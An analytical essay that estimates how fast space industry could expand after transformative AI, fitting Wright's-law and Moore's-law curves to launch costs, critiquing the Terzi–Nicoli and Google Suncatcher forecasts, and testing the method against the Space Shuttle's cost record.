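# Estimating space expansion after transformative AI from present space-industry trends

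## What is being estimated, and where the space industry stands

Space expansion is the growth of industry beyond the Earth's surface, including satellites, power plants and data centers in orbit, and perhaps later mines and factories on the Moon, asteroids and other planets. Nearly all of that industry today consists of satellites launched from the ground, and most of the new ones relay communications. People who expect very capable AI soon have begun to ask how quickly an economy run by it could build much more. One way to start is to extrapolate the space industry's present trends (launch costs, production rates, announced plans) and then adjust for what AI would change.

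The adjustment needs a starting date, and forecasters use either the arrival of transformative AI or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Because AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its economic effects, the two could arrive years apart. A company might have AGI in its data centers well before mines, factories and launch sites look any different. A forecast for ten years after AGI is therefore different from one for ten years after transformative AI. Counting from transformative AI gives expansion a head start, since the economy has presumably built a lot of machinery by then.

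### Why people ask how soon

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year and the stock of chips for running them grows about 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort. Once AI effort matches the human total, combined research effort starts growing at roughly the AI rate.

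They list races to grab resources beyond the Earth among their "grand challenges", which are developments that force decisions that are hard to reverse. They want lawyers and governments to start now on a framework for property claims in space, because they expect institutions to have too little time to deliberate once the acceleration is under way. The urgency depends on how long after such AI arrives there will be machines that can claim anything worth having. If the gap is forty years, the rules can wait for better advice, including advice from AI, but they probably can't wait if it is only four.

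MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest where reasoning and simulation are enough, and less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Rocketry has some of both, since engineers can simulate an engine but eventually have to test a real one.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that few people have tried to estimate the gap between transformative AI and space expansion. The essay examines Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AIs would likely have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The prediction contains two claims. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all of AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that a shortage of brilliant workers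 is the main thing holding such technologies back, a claim hardly anyone has checked against a particular technology.

Epoch AI proposes a procedure for making such estimates. The forecaster first picks one technology and defines it concretely, then states assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and what physical equipment they control. The last step is to estimate how much time or what resources those workers would need. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's study of energy production after AGI, in which a minimal solar power system built by abundant robot labor could double on a timescale of weeks.

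Epoch AI argues that this kind of forecasting can be useful despite the uncertainty, and cites cases where it worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described relay satellites fixed above the equator about 19 years before there was one. Epoch AI concedes that it picked the successes. The examples are also limited because both men showed that something was possible without calculating when it would happen.

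Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests reasoning from a lower bound on its abilities. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build something in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. This seems right, but a finding that expert-level AIs would need thirty years wouldn't set a minimum time for smarter ones.

Extrapolating industry trends is cruder than the engineering studies Epoch AI wants, but historical cost curves already reflect failed tests, late suppliers and slow permits, which designs on paper usually leave out. The weakness of this method is that it can't account for technologies nobody has built yet.

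### Tonnes, watts and doubling times

Estimates of space expansion can use tonnes, watts or years per doubling, and the same expansion can look fast in one unit and slow in another.

Tonnes to orbit per year is the figure closest to the launch business. SpaceX, the largest launch company, defines "mass to orbit" in its stock-market prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as the payload deployed to orbit in a given period. Much of that payload later comes down or stops working, so the yearly flow differs from the mass in use. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell keeps tallies that the trade press relies on. His *Satellite statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages, 2026) lists 11,640 tonnes of working payloads in orbit in late November 2026. The site puts all payload ever launched at about 45,800 tonnes, although that total includes Space Shuttle orbiters, which flew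 home.

For running AI in space, the power installed there, in gigawatts, matters more than the tonnes launched. An orbital data center is a group of satellites that carry AI chips and power them with sunlight, and SpaceX expects to begin deploying them as early as 2028. SpaceX S-1 Decoder (2026), an anonymous website that annotates the company's filing, quotes a plan for 100 gigawatts of satellites a year, which would require launching about one million tonnes a year, or one tonne per 100 kilowatts. At that ratio, all the mass launched worldwide in 2025 would have supplied about 0.3 gigawatts, roughly a third of the power of one very large data center on the ground. The ratio comes from a plan rather than a measurement, and it could change. If engineers halve the mass needed per kilowatt, the same launches will supply twice the power. Launching mining equipment would add tonnes but no power.

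Doubling time is the time in which a growing stock of machines, or its output, doubles. For steady growth at a yearly rate g it is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

*Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, a University of Cambridge account of research by the economists Alessio Terzi and Francesco Nicoli, reports that payload launched grew 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown 31% a year since 2020. At the earlier rate, payload doubles in almost 18 years, and at the later rate in about 2.6 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which period is extrapolated.

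Both are doubling times for traffic leaving the Earth. The doubling time of industry off the Earth is a different quantity, because machines in space might one day make more machines. Suppose a 100-tonne factory doubled itself every year from local materials. After ten years it would weigh 102,400 tonnes, while launching at the 2025 rate for the same ten years would put up about 32,000 tonnes. If the factory took five years to double, it would weigh only 400 tonnes after ten years, far less than the mass launched. No such factory exists, so there is no trend in this quantity to extrapolate.

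### Payload, cost, price and reuse

Payload is the cargo that reaches the target orbit, excluding the propellant, engines and structure that got it there. The usual reference point is low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km above the Earth. Capacity and actual payload differ a good deal. SpaceX lists Falcon 9's capacity to low Earth orbit as about 23 tonnes, but only when no part of the rocket is recovered. According to figures in BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, SpaceX carried 2,225 tonnes of spacecraft on 165 launches in 2025, an average of 13.5 tonnes per launch.

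Launch cost is what the operator spends to put a kilogram into low Earth orbit, and launch price is what a customer pays per kilogram. Prices are easier to find. Longyield, an investment newsletter, reports Falcon list prices from $74 million. Dividing that by a capacity of 23 tonnes gives a price of about $3,200 per kilogram, and dividing it by 13.5 tonnes gives about $5,500. The prospectus quotes a "launch cost" of $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9, credited to NASA, but this is probably also a price, because it is so close to price divided by capacity. Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*, find that the filing leaves key questions about the cost structure of launch unresolved.

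The distinction between launch cost and launch price matters because a dominant company can cut its costs without lowering its prices. Of the 165 Falcon launches in 2025, longyield counts 123 that carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet network, so no outside customer paid list price for them. SpaceX would pay only the launch cost for its own expansion into space, while anyone else would have to pay the launch price.

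Reuse is the main reason to expect cost to keep falling. A rocket has a booster, which does the early lifting, and an upper stage, which goes on to orbit. For a rocket that recovers only its booster, as Falcon 9 does, launch cost is roughly

(B/n + U + F) / m,

where B is the cost of building the booster, n the number of flights it makes, U the cost of a new upper stage, F everything that recurs at each flight (propellant, refurbishment, staff, the pad) and m the payload. SpaceX has reflown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times. But most of the gain comes early. Ten flights already cut the booster's share per flight to 10% of its building cost, and 34 flights only bring that down to 3%. From there on the discarded upper stage and the recurring costs make up nearly the whole bill. Full reuse, recovering and reflying both stages, attacks U as well. It does nothing for F unless refurbishment is also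 quick and cheap.

### The industry at the end of 2026

Launch counts for the same year differ between sources, mostly for mundane reasons. McDowell counts 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025, while a SpaceNews analysis quoted in AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) counts 324 because it leaves out five Starship tests that by design did not reach orbit. Tonnage estimates differ more. For 2025, BryceTech gives 2,712 tonnes and McDowell 3,194, with some of the masses estimated, while Terzi and Nicoli's Cambridge figure is about 4,900. A plausible explanation for the higher figure is that Terzi and Nicoli added up what the rockets could have carried. At 23 tonnes each, 165 Falcon launches would total about 3,800 tonnes, or 77% of their figure, which is close to the 80% share they give SpaceX. Whatever the reason, the Cambridge series can't be reliably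 joined to either of the others.

| Measure | Latest position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launch attempts, worldwide | 329 in 2025; 226 by late September 2026 | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| Payload launched, worldwide | 3,194 t in 2025; 2,121 t by late September 2026 | Jonathan's Space Pages |
| SpaceX's share of payload mass | 82% in 2025 | BryceTech |
| Active satellites | 17,316 on 26 November 2026, of which 11,177 Starlinks | Jonathan's Space Pages |
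| Starship (SpaceX) | In orbit since September 2026; full reuse not yet shown | See below |
| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | Grounded; next flight planned for January 2027 | See below |
| Chinese reusable rockets | Two reached orbit in December 2025; both lost their boosters on landing | See below |

Most fast forecasts depend on Starship. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tonnes with full reuse. In November 2026, for the first time, the launch tower caught an upper stage returning from orbit (CBS News, *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge*, 2026). SpaceX had planned to recover both stages on that flight. The booster came down offshore instead, though the company had caught boosters on three earlier flights (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026).

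New Glenn, the large rocket built by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, has not flown since a test accident in May damaged its Florida launch site. *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a target date later than the company's public goal of flying again by the end of 2026. The two Chinese rockets in the table are Zhuque-3, from the private company LandSpace, and the state-built Long March 12A. Their entry is a year old, and later flights may have made it out of date.

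The measures also moved in different directions in 2026. *В августе 2026 года ракеты стартовали почти каждый день* (Dexter, 2026) counted 205 orbital launches in the first eight months, a pace of about 307 a year, slightly below 2025. McDowell's tonnage to late September points to about 2,900 tonnes for the year, also lower than in 2025. But active satellites rose by about a fifth in eleven months, from the 14,300 that Aviation Week reported from McDowell's data for the end of 2025. Then in November, *A vision of the future* (Wall, 2026) noted the first month in four years without a Falcon 9 Starlink launch. The same month, a single Starship launched 26 next-generation Starlinks, according to *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Starship takes over Starlink launches, the number of launches could fall for a while as tonnage rises, and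 extrapolating from launch counts would then wrongly suggest that the industry was shrinking.

### The order of work

An estimate starts with a fitted trend, usually a form of Wright's law, the observed pattern that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The next step is to test the curve on the past by checking what it would have predicted for the Space Shuttle or Falcon 9 before they flew. The estimate is then corrected by converting production rates into tonnes actually launched, adding the usual delay to announced dates, and checking that somebody would pay for the capacity.

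AI's effect should be estimated only after the trend is corrected, because applying a tenfold speed-up to an uncorrected trend would also magnify its errors. Instead of assuming one speed-up for all the work of building and flying hardware, the estimate should separate the design and planning that AI could shorten from the tests, physical processes and permits that would still take time.

The growth model comes last and may well affect the estimate more than everything before it. If all the hardware must be launched from Earth, factories, launch pads and rockets limit how fast expansion can go. But if machines in space can make most of their own successors, the launch trend mainly determines when the first load arrives.

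## Fitting a curve to the cost of launch

Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who in 1936 described the fixed fall in cost per doubling for airplanes. Economists have since found the same pattern in solar panels, transistors and many industrial chemicals. For launch, the law takes the form

c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α),

where z is all the payload launched so far, c is the cost per kilogram, z₀ and c₀ are their values at a chosen starting date, and α sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling z multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). With α = 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lie between 5% and 40%. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a rate near zero.

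The main alternative is a trend in calendar time. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years, and forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage a year, however much anyone produces:

c = c₀ × e^(−mt),

with m the yearly rate of decline.

Past data rarely separate Moore's law from Wright's because, as Sahal pointed out in 1979, the two give the same cost curve when cumulative production grows at a steady rate. If that rate is r, then t = ln(z/z₀)/r, and substituting this into Moore's formula gives Wright's formula with α = m/r. For example, if cost falls at 4% a year while cumulative payload grows at 12%, α is one third and the fitted learning rate is 21%, even if launch experience did nothing to reduce cost.

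*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested both laws on 51 products. It made forecasts from past dates, using the preceding few years of data, and compared them with what happened. The errors were about the same size for both laws. Cumulative production is a running total, so the ups and downs of yearly output mostly average out and the total follows a fairly steady trend over time.

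Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the pace of production changes sharply, as it would in an AI-driven expansion. If the launch rate jumped tenfold in 2030, Moore's law would give the same cost for 2035 as without the jump, while Wright's law would give a much lower one. The forecasts can also diverge without a jump. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) fits both laws to the lifespan of spacecraft, not to launch cost, and the two curves diverge when extended into the future.

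### Sixty-five years of launches

In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) fitted Wright's law to 4,405 launches of more than 330 rocket configurations between 1960 and 2025. They found that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868 in 2024 dollars. Most of the early fall came during the race to the Moon. Cost then stayed near $20,000 until the early 1990s, when it began to drop again.

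Over the whole period α is 0.34, so each doubling of cumulative payload went with a 21.2% fall in cost. This is slightly steeper than the 20.2% reported for solar panels and well above the 15.5% for transatlantic freight in the age of steam. Solar panels got cheaper by a much larger factor overall, but over many more doublings. A Moore's law trend, with cost falling 2.9% a year, fits the launch data a little less well.

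Terzi and Nicoli use the "unit flyaway cost", which is the cost of making one launch-ready rocket, including overhead, tooling and quality control but not earlier research and development. They divide it by the rocket's maximum payload, so a half-empty launch counts as a full one. That accounts for much of the gap between their 2025 tonnage and Jonathan McDowell's. Dividing the same spending by McDowell's tonnage would give about $5,900 per kilogram, although part of the difference arises because Terzi and Nicoli convert flights to higher orbits into their low-orbit equivalent.

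Leaving out development costs matters most for a new vehicle. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) uses a projected cost of $10 billion for developing Starship. That adds $1,000 per kilogram if spread over 10,000 tonnes of payload, but only $27 if spread over 370,000 tonnes.

Terzi and Nicoli also split the fall in cost into the part due to rockets of the same family getting cheaper and the part due to payload moving to cheaper families. Before 1995, the move to cheaper families accounted for the entire fall, while costs within families rose. Since then both have contributed, but the move between families has contributed more. Within a family, each doubling of payload cuts cost by only about 6%, or 8% since the end of the Cold War. So the 21.2% mostly reflects new rockets replacing old ones, and much less how quickly any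 one rocket gets cheaper with practice.

### Where $300 a kilogram comes from

The paper's central forecast is a launch cost of $1,600 per kilogram in 2030 and $300 in 2040, or $1,569 and $273 in the University of Cambridge account. These figures can't come from extending the 21.2% curve. If cost falls 21.2% with each doubling of the total payload ever launched, going from $3,868 to $273 takes about 11 doublings, or a roughly 2,200-fold increase. Starting from 45,000 tonnes, close to McDowell's count, the total would have to reach 100 million tonnes by 2040.

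The central scenario has far less traffic than that. It assumes that yearly payload grows 13.3% a year, the average since 2010, and reaches about 32,000 tonnes in 2040. Adding up the years gives around 230,000 tonnes, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling cuts the cost by 21.2%, it would fall to about $2,100.

The rest of the fall comes from a steeper slope. A statistical test identified a change in the curve in 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew, and Terzi and Nicoli used the slope since then for their projection. Their costs and tonnages imply a slope between 60% and 65% per doubling. The table keeps their payload growth and the 45,000-tonne starting total and changes only the learning rate.

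| Learning rate | What it describes | Cost per kg in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Within rocket families since the Cold War | $3,100 |
| 21.2% | All launches, 1960–2025 | $2,100 |
| 44% | All launches since the Cold War | $850 |
| 64% | Slope implied by the published forecast | $270 |

Terzi and Nicoli test other scenarios, but these vary the growth of payload and keep the same steep slope, so they don't test the assumption that matters most. Even in the most cautious scenario, the 2040 cost is 75% below today's.

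There are good reasons to doubt that such a slope can last. Its learning rate is well above the usual 5% to 40%. Very high rates often appear when new production adds little to the cumulative total, because a cost decline with other causes is then spread over very few doublings. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, milk has an apparent learning rate of 83%. Launch after 2010 looks like a milder case. Falcon 9 cut costs sharply within a few years, while the cumulative total still included every Soviet and American launch since 1960.

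The savings from switching to cheaper rockets are also limited. SpaceX already launches most payload, so moving the rest onto Falcon 9 can't cut launch costs as much as the switch did in the 2010s, and another large fall would require a new rocket.

Terzi and Nicoli think their forecast is, if anything, too cautious. When they fitted the curve to data up to 2015 and projected it to 2025, actual costs were lower than projected, and payload since 2020 has grown more than twice as fast as the 13.3% they assume. They also expect Starship to cost about $1,000 per kilogram when it enters service and perhaps less than $500 within a few years. Those figures would make $300 by 2040 believable, but they are estimates for a particular vehicle, and a reader who accepts them has little need for the curve.

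In an interview for *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (Choi, 2026), Terzi attributes the acceleration to commercial space and Falcon 9's reusability, and adds that "forecasting at moments of structural break is very hard in general".

### Google's estimate and how easily it moves

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) made a launch forecast for Google's Suncatcher project, a design for orbital data centers. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, they fitted a curve to launch prices (which need not follow costs) from SpaceX alone. SpaceX's lowest price fell from at least $30,000 per kilogram on Falcon 1, its first rocket, to about $1,800 on Falcon Heavy, by which time the company had launched about 400 tonnes. That gives a learning rate of about 20%.

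They then ask how much more SpaceX must launch to reach $200 per kilogram, which they treat as the point where the cost of launching power starts to be comparable to the cost of electricity for data centers on the ground. The price has to fall ninefold. Each doubling of the mass launched multiplies the price by 0.8, so it takes ln 9 / −ln 0.8, or 9.85, doublings. Since 2^9.85 is about 920, the 400 tonnes must grow to roughly 370,000 tonnes.

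Launching that mass would take about 1,800 flights of a future Starship with a planned capacity of 200 tonnes, or 180 a year for ten years. The current version, designed for 100 tonnes, would have to fly twice as often. All the world's rockets together would need more than a century at the 2025 rate.

Small changes in the inputs change the total a lot, as the paper warns. Each row below shows the total with one assumption changed.

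| Changed assumption | Mass needed to reach $200/kg |
|---|---|
| None (20%, from $1,800 and 400 t) | 370,000 t |
| Learning rate of 24% | 100,000 t |
| Learning rate of 18% | 860,000 t |
| Learning rate of 15% | 4.7 million t |
| Starting price of $3,600 | 3.2 million t |
| Starting mass of 4,000 t | 3.7 million t |

These alternatives are all plausible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got rates of 18% to 24% by choosing other price sources and starting dates. Su and colleagues use 15% in their model of the American launch industry. They had no cost data to estimate a rate from, so they chose one consistent with NASA's figures for aerospace manufacturing. The Suncatcher paper itself uses $3,600 as the current price of a reusable Falcon 9. SpaceX launched more than 2,200 tonnes in 2025 alone, so anyone who thinks $1,800 is still about the right price today should use a much larger starting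 mass.

The curve is also based on only three rockets, with a sharp drop in price at each of the two changes of vehicle. Working backwards from 400 tonnes at 20% per doubling puts the $30,000 price at a cumulative total of only 64 kilograms. More than half the doublings therefore happened within the first ten tonnes, which is less than an average Falcon 9 carries in one flight. It's a stretch to count those early doublings as experience and then expect the same percentage price reduction from doublings that take thousands of flights.

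Suncatcher and Terzi and Nicoli forecast similar launch costs, but this agreement is only weak support for either forecast because their assumptions differ so much. Terzi and Nicoli combine a steep slope with modest traffic, with the whole world launching about 104,000 tonnes between 2026 and 2035 in their central scenario. Suncatcher uses an ordinary slope, and its target requires one company to launch more than three times that amount.

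### Costing the rocket directly

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues check their curve with a bottom-up estimate of the cost of the planned 200-tonne Starship, much like the earlier formula's estimate for Falcon 9. Where figures for Starship don't exist, they use Falcon 9's.

Launching on Starship would cost SpaceX an estimated $460 or so per kilogram if it discards every Starship after one flight, at most about $60 if each part flies ten times, and less than $15 if each part flies a hundred times. As with Falcon 9's booster, the early reuses save most of the money. The prices SpaceX charges customers may differ from these costs.

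The estimate for a hundred flights depends heavily on refurbishment. The paper assumes, based on Falcon 9, that each refurbishment costs about 1% as much as the vehicle. Raising this to 15% lifts the estimate to $38 per kilogram. But if the hardware costs about $450 per kilogram when used once, refurbishment at 15% would alone cost about $68 per kilogram, so the paper seems to apply the 15% to less than the whole vehicle. The 1% assumption is optimistic because Starship's upper stage undergoes far more heating on its return from orbit than a Falcon 9 booster does.

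Reuse and practice can't remove the propellant. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put it at about $8 per kilogram of payload, assuming liquid oxygen at $200 a tonne and methane at up to $700. For a 200-tonne payload that is $1.6 million a flight. A better form of Wright's law would therefore have a floor, f:

c = f + (c₀ − f) × (z / z₀)^(−α).

Only the part of the price above the floor falls with experience. Correcting for this hardly matters for Suncatcher's own curve, because at 20% per doubling the uncorrected price would reach $8 only after about 8 billion tonnes. With the 64% slope, it would reach $8 after about 3 million tonnes. SpaceX's plan for 100 gigawatts of satellites a year would launch 3 million tonnes in three years, so the slope would have to flatten well before then.

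Cheaper energy could lower the floor on launch costs, since energy accounts for much of the cost of making liquid oxygen and could account for much of the cost of methane. But materials tend to get cheaper slowly. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that Wright found a learning rate of only 5% for the raw materials in airplanes and a much higher rate for labor, although raw materials may already have been near their own cost floor.

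The bottom-up estimate assumes that the rocket works as planned. It roughly agrees with the curve on $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s, but that agreement supports the figure only to the extent that the two methods have independent inputs, and both depend on Starship flying often and cheaply.

### What a good fit leaves open

Terzi and Nicoli report that Wright's law explains 95% of the variation in launch cost since 2000. This is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because almost any two quantities that each follow a steady trend will correlate strongly.

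*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains why such a fit can't establish that launching more makes launch cheaper. Lower costs attract more customers, so falling costs may be causing the increase in launches. Progress in other industries may also lower costs over time, and because experience usually grows steadily over time too, a regression can't separate the two effects.

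To get around this, they turned to American military production in the Second World War. The army ordered what it needed at the front whatever the price, and output rose and then fell, so experience and time no longer moved together. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed per vehicle kept falling as the total built went up. Across hundreds of products, they attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a decline that would have happened anyway.

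If the fall in launch costs divides the same way, half of the 0.34 exponent is due to experience, and doubling the payload would by itself cut cost by about 11% instead of 21%. Wartime truck production differs from space launch, and the effect varied a lot between products. Still, a forecaster who assumes a higher launch rate should use the 11% figure, or at least test it.

Reuse raises a further problem, because Wright's law originally related cost to the number of units built. Suncatcher's 370,000 tonnes would take about 1,800 flights. At a hundred flights per vehicle, SpaceX would need to build fewer than twenty Starships, which would give it little practice at manufacturing them. The learning would have to come from flying, inspecting and refurbishing, for which Falcon 9's booster is almost the only precedent.

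Experience also makes launches more reliable, which cost per kilogram doesn't measure. Su and colleagues find that doubling a rocket family's launches over the previous two years raises its chance of success by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 96%, which removes around a third of failures. For a $500 million navigation satellite launched on a $65 million Falcon 9, that improvement is worth $6.6 million a flight. In their model, know-how also fades, with half of it gone after a year without a launch. If that is roughly right, tonnes launched in the 1960s should add almost nothing to the industry's experience today.

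*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three ways of producing energy. Coal has shown no long-term trend in price over 150 years, nuclear power became two or three times more expensive, and solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper. The paper models cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year's cost is last year's plus an average change and an unpredictable one. The unpredictable changes add up, so the likely forecast error grows the further ahead the curve is extended. After a bad decade, the model projects cost from its new level instead of assuming a return to the old trend line.

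For steady growth, Lafond and colleagues give the expected squared error of a forecast, measured in the logarithm of cost, as

σ² × (τ + τ²/m),

where σ is the size of a typical yearly surprise, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years of data. The τ stands for surprises still to come and the τ²/m for having estimated the slope from a short record. Take 15 years of data since the 2010 break, and borrow solar's σ of 0.145 for want of a better one. Five years ahead, the typical error is a factor of about 1.45. Fifteen years ahead it is a factor of 2.2, so a forecast of $300 for 2040 really means something like $135 to $660, and about one time in three the outcome should fall outside even that. This assumes that the forecaster already knows how much the world will launch.

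Terzi and Nicoli fit the levels of cost and payload instead of their yearly changes, which in effect assumes that cost returns to the trend line after a shock. They defend this by showing that cumulative payload follows a steady trend. But their own test can't rule out that launch cost is a random walk. If it is one, cost has no tendency to return to any steady trend line, and their error bars are probably too narrow.

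### Would AI steepen the curve?

AI could lead to more factories and more flights without changing the learning rate. Each doubling of cumulative tonnage would then come sooner, but the price at a given cumulative tonnage would be the same. If SpaceX's yearly tonnage grew 31% a year from its 2025 level, reaching Suncatcher's 370,000 tonnes would take about 14 years. If yearly tonnage doubled every year, it would take between six and seven years.

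A steeper curve would mean getting more improvement out of each tonne launched. This is possible, since AI engineers might learn more from every flight's data and redesign parts between flights. Wright's law has no place for this, because production is its only input. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes a two-factor version that treats research separately:

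c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α) × (R / R₀)^(−β),

where R is the accumulated research effort. Fitting the one-factor law to past data credits production with everything that research achieved. That does no harm while the two grow together. With abundant AI researchers they might not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 0.34 splits evenly, with α and β both 0.17. If AI multiplies accumulated research a hundredfold while cumulative payload only doubles, cost falls by 59%, compared with 21% under the one-factor law. On a plot of cost against payload, the curve would appear to become much steeper, although neither exponent had changed.

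The 59% deserves little weight. The even split is a guess, and the formula assumes that a hundred times as much research would continue to produce gains at the old rate, even with hardly any more flights to test it on. Rocketry research and flying depend on each other, so if engineers can't settle a question without flying the rocket, a larger R does little until z has grown too.

The history of launch also suggests that a steeper learning rate for existing rockets wouldn't matter much. At the 8% rate found within rocket families, a hundredfold increase in a family's cumulative payload cuts its cost by 43%. Replacing the rocket has cut costs by more. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) describes SpaceX and Blue Origin as pursuing lower cost per kilogram through greater lift, larger cargo fairings and reuse, all of which are features of a new design. An estimate should therefore use a modest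 learning rate for each rocket and treat the next one as a separate step, with its own cost and date. AI would then lower launch cost mainly by bringing that date forward, and a learning rate can't be used to estimate by how much.

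## Testing the curve on the Space Shuttle and Falcon 9

The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case of a cost forecast for a new rocket, because NASA had to defend its numbers before building anything. In 1969 the agency hoped for $1 million to $2.5 million per flight, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. By early 1972 it expected $7.7 million with liquid-fueled boosters, or $10 million to $13 million with the solid-fueled boosters it eventually chose, according to NASA's fact sheet *Space Shuttle* (1972). The fact sheet also forecast 30 to 40 missions a year and a life of 100 missions for each orbiter, the winged part that carried crew and cargo.

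Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) made the economic case for the Shuttle in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*. Working for the consulting firm Mathematica, they listed the missions the United States might fly from 1979 to 1990 and compared the cost of flying them on the Shuttle, on existing rockets and on improved throwaway rockets. The missions required 514 Shuttle flights (43 a year), or 624 (52 a year) with more military missions. With future costs discounted at 10% a year, the Shuttle would pay for itself at 25 to 30 flights a year. That rate looked easy to reach, since American activity in the late 1960s had been equivalent to 61 Shuttle flights a year.

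Even on these figures, the Shuttle was no cheaper for launches than existing rockets. In the tables for the 514-flight program, developing and flying either launch system costs about $12.2 billion. The whole $7.3 billion saving comes from satellites, which the Shuttle was supposed to bring back for repair and reuse.

NASA nevertheless advertised a launch cost of $160 per pound, or about $350 per kilogram. According to GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), an audit for Congress, NASA got this figure by dividing the cost of one launch by the Shuttle's maximum payload, leaving out $8.1 billion of development and procurement. The planned payloads averaged only about 12% of the maximum. Using the planned payloads and the full cost, GAO calculated $3,500 per pound, compared with $3,100 for existing rockets.

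The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years. Pielke (2011), in a letter written with Radford Byerly, puts spending up to 2010 at more than $192 billion, with 131 flights flown by then. The table compares that record with NASA's March 1972 forecast. Both include development costs and are in 2010 dollars (consumer prices rose about 5.4-fold from 1971 to 2010).

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 581 in 12 years | 135 in 30 years |
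| Flights per year | 48 | 4 to 5 |
| Total launch system cost | $87 billion | $192 billion |
| Cost per flight | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| Cost per kilogram at full load | $5,000 | $54,500 |

The last outcome figure is from Su and colleagues. Cost per flight was ten times the forecast, mostly because NASA made fewer than a quarter of the forecast flights. Total spending was a little over twice the forecast.

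### Why the Shuttle flew so seldom

The cost of a flight in a given year is roughly

v + W/N,

where v is what each extra flight adds (propellant, a new fuel tank), W is the yearly cost of the workforce and facilities, and N is the number of flights. The Shuttle needed 35,000 people to service and maintain it, according to Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011). At 48 flights a year, that would have been about 730 person-years of work per flight. At four or five flights a year it was nearly 8,000. NASA couldn't lay off most of these people between flights, so a low launch rate made every launch expensive.

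The launch rate depended on quick refurbishment. NASA told GAO that three orbiters, with crews working two shifts five days a week, could fly all 581 planned flights. Each orbiter would have had to fly about every three weeks. NASA also expected the Shuttle to need fewer launch workers than the smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC, and about as many maintenance workers as the Air Force's C-5A cargo plane. GAO thought this was optimistic, but nobody had data from a reusable orbiter to check it. Years later, NASA's *Space Shuttle Operations and Infrastructure* used recorded maintenance times to link the slow turnaround to the design of the vehicle and its ground systems.

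Accidents reduced the rate further. NASA had planned on losing no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. It lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, on the program's 113th flight, and grounded the fleet for more than two years each time.

There was also much less to launch than NASA had forecast. While GAO was still auditing the 581-flight plan, NASA replaced it with a 779-flight plan, which raised the claimed saving from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. GAO warned that the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the rockets. The forecasts assumed the Shuttle would carry nearly all American payloads, and that there would be about as many as in the 1960s. By 1988, after overruns and accidents, President Reagan was directing the government to encourage private rockets instead.

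It's hard to say how much of the shortfall was due to refurbishment and how much to demand. A Shuttle that flew cheaply every week might have attracted more payloads, but its launch costs couldn't have fallen that far without them.

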